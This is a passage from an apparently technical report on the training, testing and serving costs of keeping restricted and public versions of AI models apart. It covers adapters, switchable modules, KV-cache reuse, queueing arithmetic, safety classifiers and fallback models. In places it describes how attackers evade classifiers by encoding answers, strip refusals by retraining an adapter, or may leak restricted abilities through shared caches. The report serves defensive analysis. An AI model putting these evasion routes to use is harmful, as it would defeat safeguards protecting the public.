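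The likely explanation is that the labelled text teaches each module to specialise in a subject. When the model trains on unlabelled text about that subject, the module already handles it best, so it takes in most of what the model learns from that text. The team did not test this explanation directly.

Losing half the labels is a severe test, since the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of its targets. But a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly, such as material in an unusual language or format. A module trained without labelled examples of such text might not absorb it as well.

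Even the fully labelled test probably left some restricted material in the core. The team labelled text by its source, so a virology paper counted as virology, but an educational web page about viruses presumably did not. This would make every method look worse at removing virology than it would with more careful labels.

### Larger models and untested steps

To test whether the results depend on model size, the team trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, giving larger models more text. They compared versions that kept virology but lacked the other three subjects. As the models grew, the ratio for the missing subjects fell and the core stayed close to the baseline. GRAM and adapters gave results close to those of filtering at every size. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language that it can pick up from any text, while a larger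 one learns more that is specific to each subject.

The evidence is weaker at the top of this range, where the team trained each model only once. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology. The team attributes this to a change in how it combined updates during training and does not count it as a real advantage.

Nobody has shown that GRAM works at the scale of Fable or GPT-6 Astra. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that GRAM would be complicated to build into a company's training system, and that it may be impossible for any method to separate abilities that overlap heavily. Hacking and ordinary programming seem to be an example, since Moonshot's filtering had only a small effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

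The team did not test post-training, which is the most important gap for a commercial developer. Teaching the model to follow instructions could strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. If it weakened the separation, the developer might have to post-train each profile separately and would lose part of the saving. There is some encouraging evidence from filtered models, which Rathi and Radford found learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, even though they knew little medicine.

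### Testing and documenting each version

A developer also has to test what it releases. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from cybersecurity to the model's honesty. Anthropic generally tested Mythos to learn what the model can do and Fable to learn what the public would experience, and it states in each section which one it used. Some tests also used a third variant that had no safeguard training.

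A developer can reuse much of this work when the versions share weights. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June, it assessed how often Mythos 5 deceived users or cooperated with misuse, and concluded that Fable 5 would behave similarly because both were the same underlying model. It could not have assumed this if it had trained the two separately. OpenAI's separately trained cybersecurity models each need their own tests.

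The extra work for a pair like Anthropic's is mostly in testing the safeguards. For Fable 5.1, the company measured which requests the classifiers blocked, had internal and external testers try to get around them, and studied how falling back to another model affected behaviour. These tests take up only about nine pages of the card, but page count is a poor measure of the work involved, since one page may cover weeks of attempted jailbreaks. Having two versions also makes it easier to make mistakes in the documentation. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic had to change "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

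If the versions share weights, the developer doesn't have to pretrain or post-train a second model, and it can test the underlying abilities once. It still has to build, update and test the classifiers, as it would if it offered only the public version.

GRAM would also remove the cost of extra pretraining runs, but not the cost of testing each profile. A developer that offered all 16 combinations of four modules would have to check that each combination worked properly and that the subjects switched off in it stayed off when someone tried to restore them.

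## What does it cost to serve two separate versions?

A developer pays to serve a model for as long as people use it, in addition to the one-time cost of training. If the public and restricted versions have different weights, each needs its own running copies. For a large service, this probably adds only a few per cent to the total bill, but it can make each request to a little-used restricted version many times as expensive as a request to the public version. Versions that share weights, as Fable and Mythos do, can avoid most of this cost.

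### How one copy serves many users

To serve a model, a developer loads its weights into the memory of one or more graphics processors. Each running copy is called a replica, however many processors it uses.

A replica handles each request in two phases. During prefill it reads the whole prompt at once, and during decoding it writes the answer one token at a time. To avoid reprocessing the conversation at every step, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache (KV cache). The cache shares memory with the weights and grows with the conversation. According to *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), it needs 512 KB per token for Qwen-7B and 2,560 KB for the larger Qwen-72B.

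Decoding is slow mainly because the processors have to fetch the weights from memory at every step. A blog post, *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), gives the minimum time for one step:

time ≥ (size of weights + batch size × context length × cache per token) ÷ memory speed

The weights count only once in this formula, however many requests the replica is answering. Services therefore process many users' requests together in a batch, so that each step reads the weights once for all of them. For Llama 3 70B on A100 processors, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *inference-fleet-sim*, approximate the time per step as 8 milliseconds plus 0.65 milliseconds for every request in the batch.

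| Requests in the batch | Time for one step | Replica time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 ms | 8.7 ms |
| 6 | 11.9 ms | 2.0 ms |
| 32 | 28.8 ms | 0.9 ms |
| 128 | 91.2 ms | 0.7 ms |

A request served alone costs about 12 times as much per token as one in a batch of 128. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in batch size, so a restricted version that usually has 32 requests in progress loses little of it. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that throughput levels off at large batch sizes because the processors spend so much time fetching each request's separate cached context. Each user also gets tokens faster when the batch is small.

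Many of the largest models need bigger batches to get the same saving because they have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only a few blocks of weights, called experts. In Kimi K2.5, each token uses 8 of the 384 specialised experts in a layer, plus one that all tokens share, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. Different requests often need different experts, so the replica has to read more weights as the batch grows. If tokens chose specialised experts at random, a batch of 100 would use about 88% of them, and each request's share of the reading would be only 2.4 times smaller than a lone request's. In a batch of 1,000, it would be about 21 times smaller. A restricted version with a few hundred users would rarely fill a batch that large.

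Batching matters much less during prefill, when a replica reads the prompt. *How fast can an LLM go?* explains that the replica reads all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so in the set-ups it examines, even a single prompt keeps the processors busy calculating. A restricted version whose users submit long files and get short answers would therefore lose less efficiency from small batches than one that writes long programs.

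### A memory example

Kimi K2 has one trillion weights, which take up 1 TB of memory at one byte each. vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Instruct* gives the smallest deployment on Nvidia's H800 as 16 processors, with 80 GB of memory each. Together they hold 1.28 TB, so the weights leave 0.28 TB for users' conversations and working memory.

Suppose a developer has 32 of these processors, with 2.56 TB of memory in total. If it spreads one version over all of them, the weights take 1 TB and leave 1.56 TB for context. If it runs two versions on 16 processors each, the second set of weights takes another 1 TB and leaves only 0.56 TB. Splitting the processors this way reduces the memory for context by almost two-thirds, even though the developer serves no additional users.

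At Qwen-72B's rate, a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 256 GB of cache. The single version could hold six such conversations at once, and the two versions only one each. Newer designs need much less memory for context. Kimi K2.5's cache is about a tenth the size of the standard design's, and at that size the numbers would be about 60 and 20.

Newer models can also store their weights more compactly. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up only about 1.56 TB, according to AMD (2026), which ran one copy on eight of its MI355X processors. But deployments can be much larger than the minimum. NVIDIA offers configurations of Kimi K3 for 16 or 48 processors, and LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running Kimi K2 on 128.

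The 32-processor example exaggerates the loss for a large service. A company that needs 100 replicas already stores 100 copies of the weights, and loading the restricted version on five of them doesn't change that number. At that scale, the extra cost comes mainly from spare capacity.

### Why two services need more spare capacity than one

Demand varies from minute to minute, so a developer needs more replicas than the average load would fill. Telephone companies had the same problem with operators. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in a review of research on call centres, describe a rule that the Copenhagen Telephone Company was using by 1913:

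N = R + b√R

R is the average load, measured as the number of replicas it would keep fully busy, N is the number of replicas to run, and b sets the safety margin. About 3% of requests have to wait for a free replica when b = 2, and about 22% when b = 1.

The spare capacity a service needs grows with the square root of its load, because random fluctuations in demand from independent users partly cancel out. A service with 100 times the load has fluctuations only about 10 times as large, so it needs proportionally less spare capacity. A developer that splits its users between two versions loses some of this benefit, because an idle replica of the restricted version can't serve a surge of public requests.

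The table compares one pooled service with a split in which the restricted version gets 5% of the load, using b = 2.

| Service | Average load | Replicas needed | Average use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled service | 100 | 120 | 83% |
| Public version | 95 | 114.5 | 83% |
| Restricted version | 5 | 9.5 | 53% |
| Both versions together | 100 | 124 | 81% |

The split adds about four replicas, or 3%. Because the developer can't run part of a replica, it would need 115 for one version and 10 for the other, five more in total than the pooled service. An even split would need the most replicas, about 128.

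Chen and colleagues put the rent for an A100 or H100 processor at $1.50 to $7 an hour. At $3 an hour, a replica that runs on 16 processors costs about $420,000 a year. The pooled service would cost about $50 million a year, and the four extra replicas would add $1.7 million.

The developer can use fewer replicas if it makes restricted users wait more often. With b = 1 for the restricted version only, it would need about seven replicas for that version and 122 in total. This might suit a security firm that leaves an agent working overnight, but not one responding to an attack.

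### When the restricted version has very few users

The developer has to run at least one replica of the restricted version to answer requests immediately, however low the demand. The next table applies the same rule to smaller loads and rounds up to whole replicas. The last column compares the cost of the same amount of work with its cost on the pooled service, which needs 1.2 replicas per unit of load.

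| Average restricted load | Replicas needed | Average use | Cost compared with pooled service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 3 | 33% | 2.5 times |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 8 times |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1% | 83 times |

At $420,000 a year, a single replica costs $42 per user if 10,000 people share it and $42,000 if ten do. That annual cost is small for a company that spends $50 million on serving, which may be why a developer would accept it. For a small developer whose public version needs only two or three replicas, adding another increases serving costs substantially.

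A careful developer would run two replicas, because if there is only one and it fails, every restricted user loses access. A second replica would double the figures in the last two rows. A developer that offers the restricted version in several regions or on several companies' clouds needs at least one replica in each.

### What the calculation leaves out

Gans and colleagues report that, for call centres, the square-root rule rarely misses the best number of staff by more than one. But an operator takes one call at a time, while a replica answers many requests together and slows down gradually as the batch fills. Low use and small batches are therefore largely the same waste, and adding their costs together would count much of it twice. The rule also assumes that requests arrive independently at a known average rate. But demand rises during working hours, and many security teams could turn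 to the restricted version at once after news of a serious software flaw.

Very long requests can also increase the spare capacity a fleet needs. Chen and colleagues simulated 24 H100 processors serving an artificial workload of coding agents, in which some requests took up to 300 seconds. The fleet was large enough according to standard queueing formulas, and its processors were only about 30% busy, but the slowest 1% of requests still missed the target, waiting more than a second for their first token. Agents that hunt for software flaws also work for long periods, so a cybersecurity version may need more spare capacity than the square-root rule predicts.

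Dividing a service by the length of requests, however, can save money. In another of Chen and colleagues' simulations, a separate pool for conversations of up to 4,096 tokens reduced the number of A100 processors needed from 14 to 8, because a processor that accepts only short conversations can reserve less memory for each and handle more at once. With a limit of 512 tokens, too few requests were short enough for the separate pool, and the divided service needed 15 processors.

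A split between public and restricted users doesn't bring this benefit, because both groups can send long requests. The split also makes the load harder to share. *Token-Budget-Aware Pool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a method that moves requests from an overloaded pool to the other one, which works because both pools run the same model. A developer can't send excess public requests to the restricted version without giving the public the restricted capabilities. It could send restricted users' requests to the public version, but those users would lose the capabilities they had applied for.

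### Cached context that the other version cannot use

Services save a lot of computation by reusing KV caches. If a customer asks ten questions about one long document, the replica can process the document once and keep the cache. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026) explain in *KVShareArena* that the standard method, prefix caching, requires the same model and exactly the same text from the start of the prompt. Models with different weights calculate different values for the same text, even if they have the same design.

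A developer with two versions has to process and store shared instructions and documents once for each. The extra work is greatest when a conversation moves from one version to the other. If an approved engineer switches from the public version to the restricted one halfway through, the restricted model has to process the whole conversation from the beginning. A fallback has the same effect. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 would have had to process an average of 27 turns before it could take over from Fable 5.

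Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, tested running a model on the cache of an earlier version. Reusing the cache after an update to DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the first token arrive 2.1 to 5.1 times sooner on three sets of questions about longer texts. Answer scores held steady on one set but fell by about three and seven points on the others. With shorter texts, loading the cache took longer than processing the text again.

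The damage depended heavily on the model. Tao and colleagues tested whether models could find a value in a text of 32,000 tokens. Using the old cache made 0.5% of the newer model's correct answers wrong for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 4% for GLM-5.3, but 27% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 78% for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights.

A developer can repair a borrowed cache by recalculating part of it. *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) describes DroidSpeak, a system that recalculates only the layers that differ most between fine-tuned variants of a model. Shi and colleagues found that most repair methods they tested worked about as well when another version of the model had written the cache. One method, which relies on a trained adapter, often did worse until they retrained the adapter, which took about 20 processor-hours for each new version.

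These methods might help a developer whose restricted version is a fine-tuned copy. They would probably work less well if the developer trained filtered and unfiltered models separately from scratch, because the two would learn different internal representations.

Sharing caches could also weaken the separation between versions. Tao and colleagues gave a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, a cache from its instruction-trained successor. The base model restated the question and scored 0% with its own cache, but with the successor's cache it answered 91% correctly on texts of 2,000 tokens. The cache had carried over some of the successor's behaviour. Tao and colleagues did not test whether a restricted model's cache could give the public version abilities it was supposed to lack, so a developer would have to check this.

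### How model marketplaces share processors

A restricted version with few users still occupies processors, and cloud companies that host hundreds of models have the same problem with many of them. Xiang and colleagues, from Peking University and Alibaba, studied an hour of traffic on Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio. Of 779 models, the least popular 94.1% received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 processors.

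In slides on the same work, Xiang and colleagues calculate that each of these processors handled about 0.12 requests a second, while an efficient service for a single popular model can handle more than two. In Model Studio, a request to an unpopular model occupied about 16 times as much hardware as a request to a popular one, though differences in model size may explain part of the gap.

*MuxServe* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier system that keeps several models on the same processors permanently. It pairs popular models with unpopular ones and runs their work at the same time, since prefill uses a lot of computing power and decoding uses little. On a cluster of 32 processors, MuxServe achieved up to 1.8 times the throughput of previous systems, or handled up to 2.9 times as many requests within its time limits.

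Memory limits this approach because every model's weights must stay loaded. An 80 GB processor can hold at most two models with 14 billion weights each at the usual precision. Two versions of a trillion-weight model would need 2 TB for their weights alone, more than the 16 H800s in the memory example can hold.

Aegaeon, Alibaba's system, instead keeps idle models in the server's ordinary memory and loads them when needed. Earlier systems did this too, but they waited for a model to finish its current answers before replacing it. This limited the savings, because answers take a long time to write. In Alibaba's data, each unpopular model received a request about every 27 seconds and took nearly 17 seconds to serve it, so about 47 of every 100 models were in use at any moment.

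Aegaeon can pause a model in the middle of an answer. It saves the KV cache, loads another model, and returns to the first before its users notice. This works because a model can write faster than people need the text. In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, three models take turns on a processor:

1. Each model writes a token every 0.025 seconds, but its users need one only every 0.1 seconds.
2. Each model runs for 3 seconds and writes 120 tokens of its answers.
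3. Switching between the models takes another 3 seconds in total, so a full round lasts 12 seconds.
4. At one token every 0.1 seconds, the 120 tokens last the users exactly 12 seconds, until the model's next turn.

The switches have to be fast. Replacing a model with 13 billion weights originally took up to about 27 seconds, mostly because the software restarted from scratch. Xiang and colleagues cut the delay to under a second by keeping the software running between models and loading the next model's weights in advance. In tests, one processor could serve up to seven models.

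Alibaba then used Aegaeon to serve 47 models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. This cut the number of processors needed by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. Average processor use rose from 13–34% to 48%, and Xiang and colleagues saw no missed time limits in 70 hours of monitoring. Aegaeon no longer did better than MuxServe in a separate test that required very fast responses, with the first token within two seconds and later ones every 20 milliseconds.

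### What this means for a pair of versions

A developer with two versions can't expect to match Alibaba's 82% saving. Alibaba's processors had been mostly idle because they served dozens of little-used models, whereas a developer with one popular version and one restricted version has little idle capacity. In the example with a 5% restricted load, the two separate versions needed 125 whole replicas and a pooled service needed 120, so even perfect sharing would save only 4%. The marketplace evidence is more relevant to the cost per restricted request, which can be many times higher when few people use a model.

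The developer could let a few replicas alternate between the versions, so that both share the same reserve. Switching would take longer for a model with a trillion weights than for the models Alibaba tested. Loading the weights would take about two seconds if 16 processors each loaded an equal share at 32 GB a second, the speed Xiang and colleagues give for one common type of connection. Moving the KV caches would take additional time. A busy public service couldn't switch that slowly during every answer, but it could reassign a replica when one version was short of capacity. A developer worried about theft might still prefer to keep the restricted weights on separate machines.

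AI developers have published very little about these costs. The closest statement is in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), which explains why the company retires old models and says that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow "roughly linearly with the number of models we serve". Anthropic's developer page *Model deprecations* adds that the company retires models to ensure capacity for new ones. This supports the idea that each additional model adds a cost, even if few people use it. But Anthropic gives no amount, and it is describing old public models, each of which also needs maintenance and support.

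Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the serving cost of its restricted version. Anthropic's equal prices for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can't be used to estimate the cost of serving a second set of weights, because both models use the same weights. OpenAI's separately trained cybersecurity models would be a better test of that cost. To estimate it, an outsider would need to know how many replicas each model has, how busy they are, and whether OpenAI can use the idle ones for other work.

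## How much do adapters, shared weights and filters save?

A developer can avoid much of the cost of serving a second set of weights if its versions share most of their weights and it stores only the difference between them. It can avoid nearly all of that cost by serving everyone from the same weights and filtering the public's requests, but the public version's weights then still contain the restricted capabilities.

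### What an adapter adds to a matrix

A language model consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. The method introduced in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses r, the adapter's rank, to be far smaller than d or k. The adapter therefore contains only r × (d + k) weights, compared with d × k in W.

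For example, a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67,108,864 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 weights, or 0.4% as many. Rank 16 is realistic, since *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined 7,051 public adapters for seven models and found a median rank of 16.

An adapter adds proportionally more weights to a small matrix than to a large one. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) notes that in mixture-of-experts models, the memory for adapters grows with the number of experts. Even at 1% of the model, an adapter for the trillion-weight Kimi K2 would take about 10 GB, compared with 1 TB for a full second copy.

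The developer can merge the adapter by calculating W + BA once and saving the result as an ordinary model. A merged model runs at full speed but needs a complete copy of the weights, so merging saves no memory. To save memory, the developer keeps the adapter separate. For an input x, the replica then calculates:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

Every request needs Wx, whichever version it is for. Only requests for the restricted version need B(Ax).

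### How Punica and S-LoRA serve many adapters at once

In 2023 two research groups used this split to put requests for different adapters into one batch. The method in Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Punica*, works as follows:

1. Each request names the adapter it needs.
2. The replica multiplies the inputs of all requests by W together, so it reads the shared weights only once.
3. It sorts the requests by adapter and multiplies each group by that adapter's A and then its B. A purpose-built program for the graphics processor handles all the groups at the same time.
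4. It adds the two results for each request.

With a public and a restricted version, public requests would skip the third step. A restricted version with three users would no longer need its own replica, because their requests could run in the same batch as public ones.

Punica produced 1,044 tokens a second on an A100 processor with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, even when every request used a different adapter. This was about 12 times the throughput of existing systems, which handled these requests one at a time because they could batch only requests for the same adapter. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, produced 1,140 tokens a second with the base model alone, so adding the adapters reduced throughput by about 8%.

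*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for serving more adapters than fit in a graphics processor's memory. The system keeps all the adapters in the server's ordinary memory and copies those the current batch needs to the processor. There they share a pool of memory with the KV cache, so an adapter can use the space freed by a finished conversation. With a 7-billion-weight Llama model, the system handled 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Five merged copies on the same processor handled 2.04 requests a second, and a hundred did not fit in its memory.

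A developer with two versions should expect much less. When Sheng and colleagues ran a 13-billion-weight model with only two adapters, their system handled 4.49 requests a second, 17% more than the 3.83 handled by two merged copies.

Later systems have reported larger gains than Punica, but Kliukovkin found that readers cannot compare them. Of the 62 systems in the review, 27 used vLLM as a baseline, but "vLLM" referred to at least five set-ups, from merged copies to vLLM's own method for serving adapters. The reported gains ranged from a few per cent to 57.9 times. The median main experiment used 20 adapters, and tests with very few adapters tend to show small gains. One system was up to three times as fast as vLLM's own method with 128 adapters, but only 4–12% faster with four.

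The public code of both 2023 systems has not changed since the first half of 2024, but vLLM and its rival SGLang have adopted their methods. An organisation that hosts its own model may still not benefit from these methods, depending on its software. For example, the popular program llama.cpp lets each request choose an adapter but does not batch requests that choose different ones.

### How much adapters slow a model today

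Recent measurements show that adapters slow a model down much more than their number of weights would suggest. By that count, a rank-16 adapter should add less than 1% to the work. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) tested vLLM with batches of 16 requests, and *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* tested four hospital services that share one base model.

| Test | Model and processor | Adapters | Throughput compared with the base model |
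|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* | Qwen3.5-9B, A100 | 1 | 84% |
| | | 8 | 69% |
| | Qwen3.5-27B (compressed), A100 | 1 | 77% |
| | | 8 | 57% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B, V100 (an older processor) | 1 | 43% |
| | | 8 | 15% |
| *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* | Llama 3 8B, A100 | 4 | 55%, or 76% with Punica's program |

An adapter slows the model by more than its size would suggest because graphics processors are less efficient at small multiplications than at large ones. Serving software also tends to calculate Wx before B(Ax), although neither depends on the other.

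*EpiLoRA* (2026) describes a program that overlaps the two calculations. For steps that process 1 to 16 tokens on recent Nvidia processors, one rank-64 adapter added 35–55% to the time for each layer with vLLM's tuned software, but 4–9% with the new program. Kliukovkin reports that in tests of a complete service with 32 adapters, the gain over vLLM was only 5–9%, and only on seven of nine combinations of model and processor.

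*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with minimal overhead from three adapters on an 8-billion-weight model. But its test with adapters used a different workload from its test without them, so it is weaker evidence than tests that ran the same requests with and without adapters.

Mixture-of-experts models need extra engineering to support adapters. When vLLM's developers first added adapters to the experts of GPT-OSS 20B, users waited ten times as long for the first token as with the base model. The developers then rewrote the slowest parts.

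### When an adapter beats a second copy

In the last section's example, a pooled service needed 120 replicas. Moving 5% of the load to a restricted version with its own weights raised the total to 124. An adapter could eliminate most of the four extra replicas, but only if the developer routes requests carefully.

Suppose a batch slows to 84% of its normal speed whenever at least one request in it needs the adapter. If the developer spreads restricted requests evenly over all replicas, about 81% of batches of 32 will contain at least one, and the adapter will slow the public requests in those batches too. The service then needs about 137 replicas, more than it would with two separate sets of weights.

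If the developer instead sends restricted requests to a few replicas, only those slow down, and the total falls to about 121. Those replicas can still take public requests when they have room, which replicas of a separate restricted model could not do. Sheng and colleagues call a similar method adapter clustering, and warn that it can increase average waiting times and treat some adapters' users unfairly.

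With only two versions, the developer can also keep the adapter loaded all the time. In *LoRAForge*, Li and Voigt (2026) served 85 adapters on one processor and found that throughput rose 1.53 times when the processor had enough memory to hold them all. They also shrank the adapters to about 7.7% of their original size, and average test scores fell by at most 1.2 points out of 100. Shrinking adapters would help a developer with dozens of capability profiles more than one with a single restricted version.

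With ordinary adapters, one version of the model still cannot reuse the other's KV cache. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) tests adapters that can use the base model's cache. Kliukovkin reports that this method cuts the delay of the adapter's step by a factor of up to 58, but the developer has to train the adapter specially for it.

An adapter may also be too small to hold what the developer wants to restrict. Roland and colleagues caution that LoRA may lack the capacity to hold what a model learns in pretraining, although adapters did well in their test, which used little text on each subject. An adapter can probably hold a new way of answering security questions more easily than a whole field of biology.

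When the public and restricted versions share a replica, the serving software also has to control access. If it attaches the restricted adapter to the wrong request, a member of the public gets the restricted version. Developers would have to build this protection largely themselves, since only one of the 62 systems that Kliukovkin reviewed was designed with trust as a goal, and that one protected users' privacy.

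### Compressing the difference between two models

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and the changes may not fit into two thin matrices. A developer can still store them compactly because each one is usually small.

*BitDelta* (2024) subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps one bit for each difference, plus a scaling factor for each matrix. The bit records whether the weight went up or down. Suppose four weights changed by +0.03, −0.01, +0.02 and −0.04, and the factor is 0.025. The compressed version stores the factor and up, down, up, down, and reconstructs the changes as +0.025, −0.025, +0.025 and −0.025.

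Compression makes each change slightly wrong, but the model as a whole still behaves much like the original. After its scaling factors were adjusted to match the original's outputs, the compressed model scored within one or two points of the full fine-tuned model on tests of truthfulness and school mathematics. For a trillion-weight model, the compressed differences would take up 125 GB instead of 1 TB.

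*DeltaZip* (2023) compresses the differences between a base model and its fine-tuned versions about tenfold, and reports 2 to 12 times the baseline's throughput with comparable quality. A pair of versions would gain less, because the main test used 32 models and the baseline swapped whole models in and out of memory. The paper suggests grouping unpopular models on a few processors and giving popular ones dedicated machines, which would suit a restricted version with few users.

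This approach fits OpenAI's practice of fine-tuning a separate cybersecurity model. The developer would have to test the compressed version again, because a loss of one or two points on a mathematics test is weak evidence about rare behaviour, such as how often an agent strays from its assigned target. The approach would not work well for filtered and unfiltered models trained separately from scratch, since their weights would differ almost everywhere and by large amounts.

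### What safety classifiers cost

Because Fable and Mythos have identical weights, Anthropic pays for classifiers instead of an adapter or a second copy of the model. Two Anthropic papers on defending against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse show how much the cost of classifiers has fallen.

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one language model to check each request and another to check the answer as the main model wrote it. The classifiers increased the computation for answering a request by 23.7%. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

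In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the system's two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request, because attackers had learned to get answers in a code that looked harmless on its own. The single classifier was more secure but took 50% more computation. Two further changes then greatly reduced the computation needed.

The first was to screen all traffic with a classifier about a third the size of the main classifier, and send only what it flagged, about 10% of traffic, to the main classifier. The small classifier can be set to flag more readily, since a false alarm leads to a second check and not a refusal. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced computation by a factor of 5.4.

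The team then replaced the small model with a linear probe, which computes a score as a weighted sum of activations the main model already calculates as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combined both scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

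| System | Computation compared with the previous generation | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier first | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The final system was the cheapest and the hardest to attack, but testers found only one serious weakness in it, so the rate of such weaknesses is uncertain. The paper compares the system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The table suggests a smaller improvement, because the team's own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073% of traffic.

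The 3.5% is a share of the old classifiers' computation, not the main model's. If the old classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of answering a request, the new ones would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the two papers used different models. For the $50 million service in the last section, screening would have cost about $12 million a year with the 2025 system and about $400,000 with the 2026 one. Running a second set of weights for 5% of the load would cost $1.7 million, so classifiers became the cheaper way to separate versions only after these improvements.

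Fable's screening probably costs more than this estimate. It covers several subjects, including cybersecurity, and blocks broad areas of dual-use work, so more traffic goes to the second stage. Screening also costs more for a security firm whose requests constantly trigger the probe than for a customer who writes marketing copy.

### What a fallback model costs

The developer also has to run a fallback model to handle blocked requests. No one has published a separate measurement of this cost, but it depends mainly on whether the fallback model has customers of its own.

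Suppose 3% of the load in the 100-unit example moves to a fallback model that needs the same hardware as the main model. If other customers already give the fallback model a load of 50, the number of replicas it needs under the square-root rule rises from about 64 to 67.5. The main model needs about 3.3 fewer, so the total barely changes. Total spending could even fall if the older fallback model is cheaper to run. If the fallback model had no other customers, it would need 6.5 replicas just for the blocked requests, and the total would rise by about three.

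This leaves out the developer's cost of reprocessing the conversation and of any partial answer that the main model wrote but the user never sees.

The cost therefore tends to rise as the fallback model ages. Opus 4.8 still handles most of Fable 5.2's blocked cybersecurity requests, although Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. As customers move to the newer models, blocked requests will make up a larger share of the demand for Opus 4.8. Anthropic could then keep Opus 4.8 running mostly for blocked requests or switch to a newer fallback, as it has done for biology.

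### Why the cheapest method cannot protect published weights

Switchable modules, such as those in GRAM, are far larger than typical adapters but smaller than separate models. In Roland and colleagues' main test, each module had 49.2 million weights in a model of about 800 million, so each added roughly 6% to the model's size.

| Method | Extra memory | Batching | Effect on speed | Where the restricted capability is |
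|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | A full copy | Separate for each version | None, apart from smaller batches | In the restricted copy only, if the developer filtered the public model's data |
| Compressed difference | About 6–10% of a 16-bit copy | Shared for the base model's part | Slower for batches that use it | Partly in the difference, partly in the base model |
| Adapter | About 0.1–1% | Shared for the base model's part | Slower for batches that use it | In the adapter, if the base model never learned it |
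| Switchable modules | About 6% per module in the test | Probably shared for the core | Probably slower for batches that use them | Mostly in the module |
| Classifiers | The classifiers, and a fallback model if it has no other users | Fully shared | Little, except when a request falls back | In the weights that serve everyone |

Classifiers save the most because the two versions share every weight. For the same reason, publishing Fable's weights would also publish Mythos's. More accurate or cheaper classifiers would not change that, because even a probe works only if whoever runs the model calculates the probe's score and acts on it.

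The developer could publish the base model and keep an adapter on its own servers. The protection this gives depends on what the base model learned in training. If it learned to write exploits and then to refuse, the secret adapter mainly removes the refusals. An attacker could train a similar adapter at home by adjusting less than 1% as many weights as the model contains.

If the developer kept the restricted subject out of the base model's training data and taught it only to the adapter, the attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge. This gave some protection against a weak attacker in the fine-tuning tests by Roland and colleagues. To publish such a base model, a developer has to decide what to restrict before training. Anthropic can add a classifier that blocks a subject to Fable in a few weeks, but it would have to train a new model to remove that subject from the weights.

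## Can one released model keep some capabilities locked?

A developer that publishes a base model and keeps an adapter secret must send the adapter to every approved user who wants to run the restricted version. El Feghali and colleagues propose a design, the Tiered Language Model, in which the developer publishes all the weights in one file and gives approved users only a short secret key. The design separates harmless test abilities in small models, but nobody appears to have tried it on a model with a capability worth restricting.

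### A password in the prompt

The simplest lock is a password that the user types. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to withhold medical knowledge from anyone without a key of 10 random tokens. They used about 7,300 exchanges between patients and doctors from an online forum, and set aside a fifth for evaluation. Training favoured a detailed answer when the key appeared in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a user's message) and a refusal when it did not. They report that the key controlled access and that the model kept its general ability.

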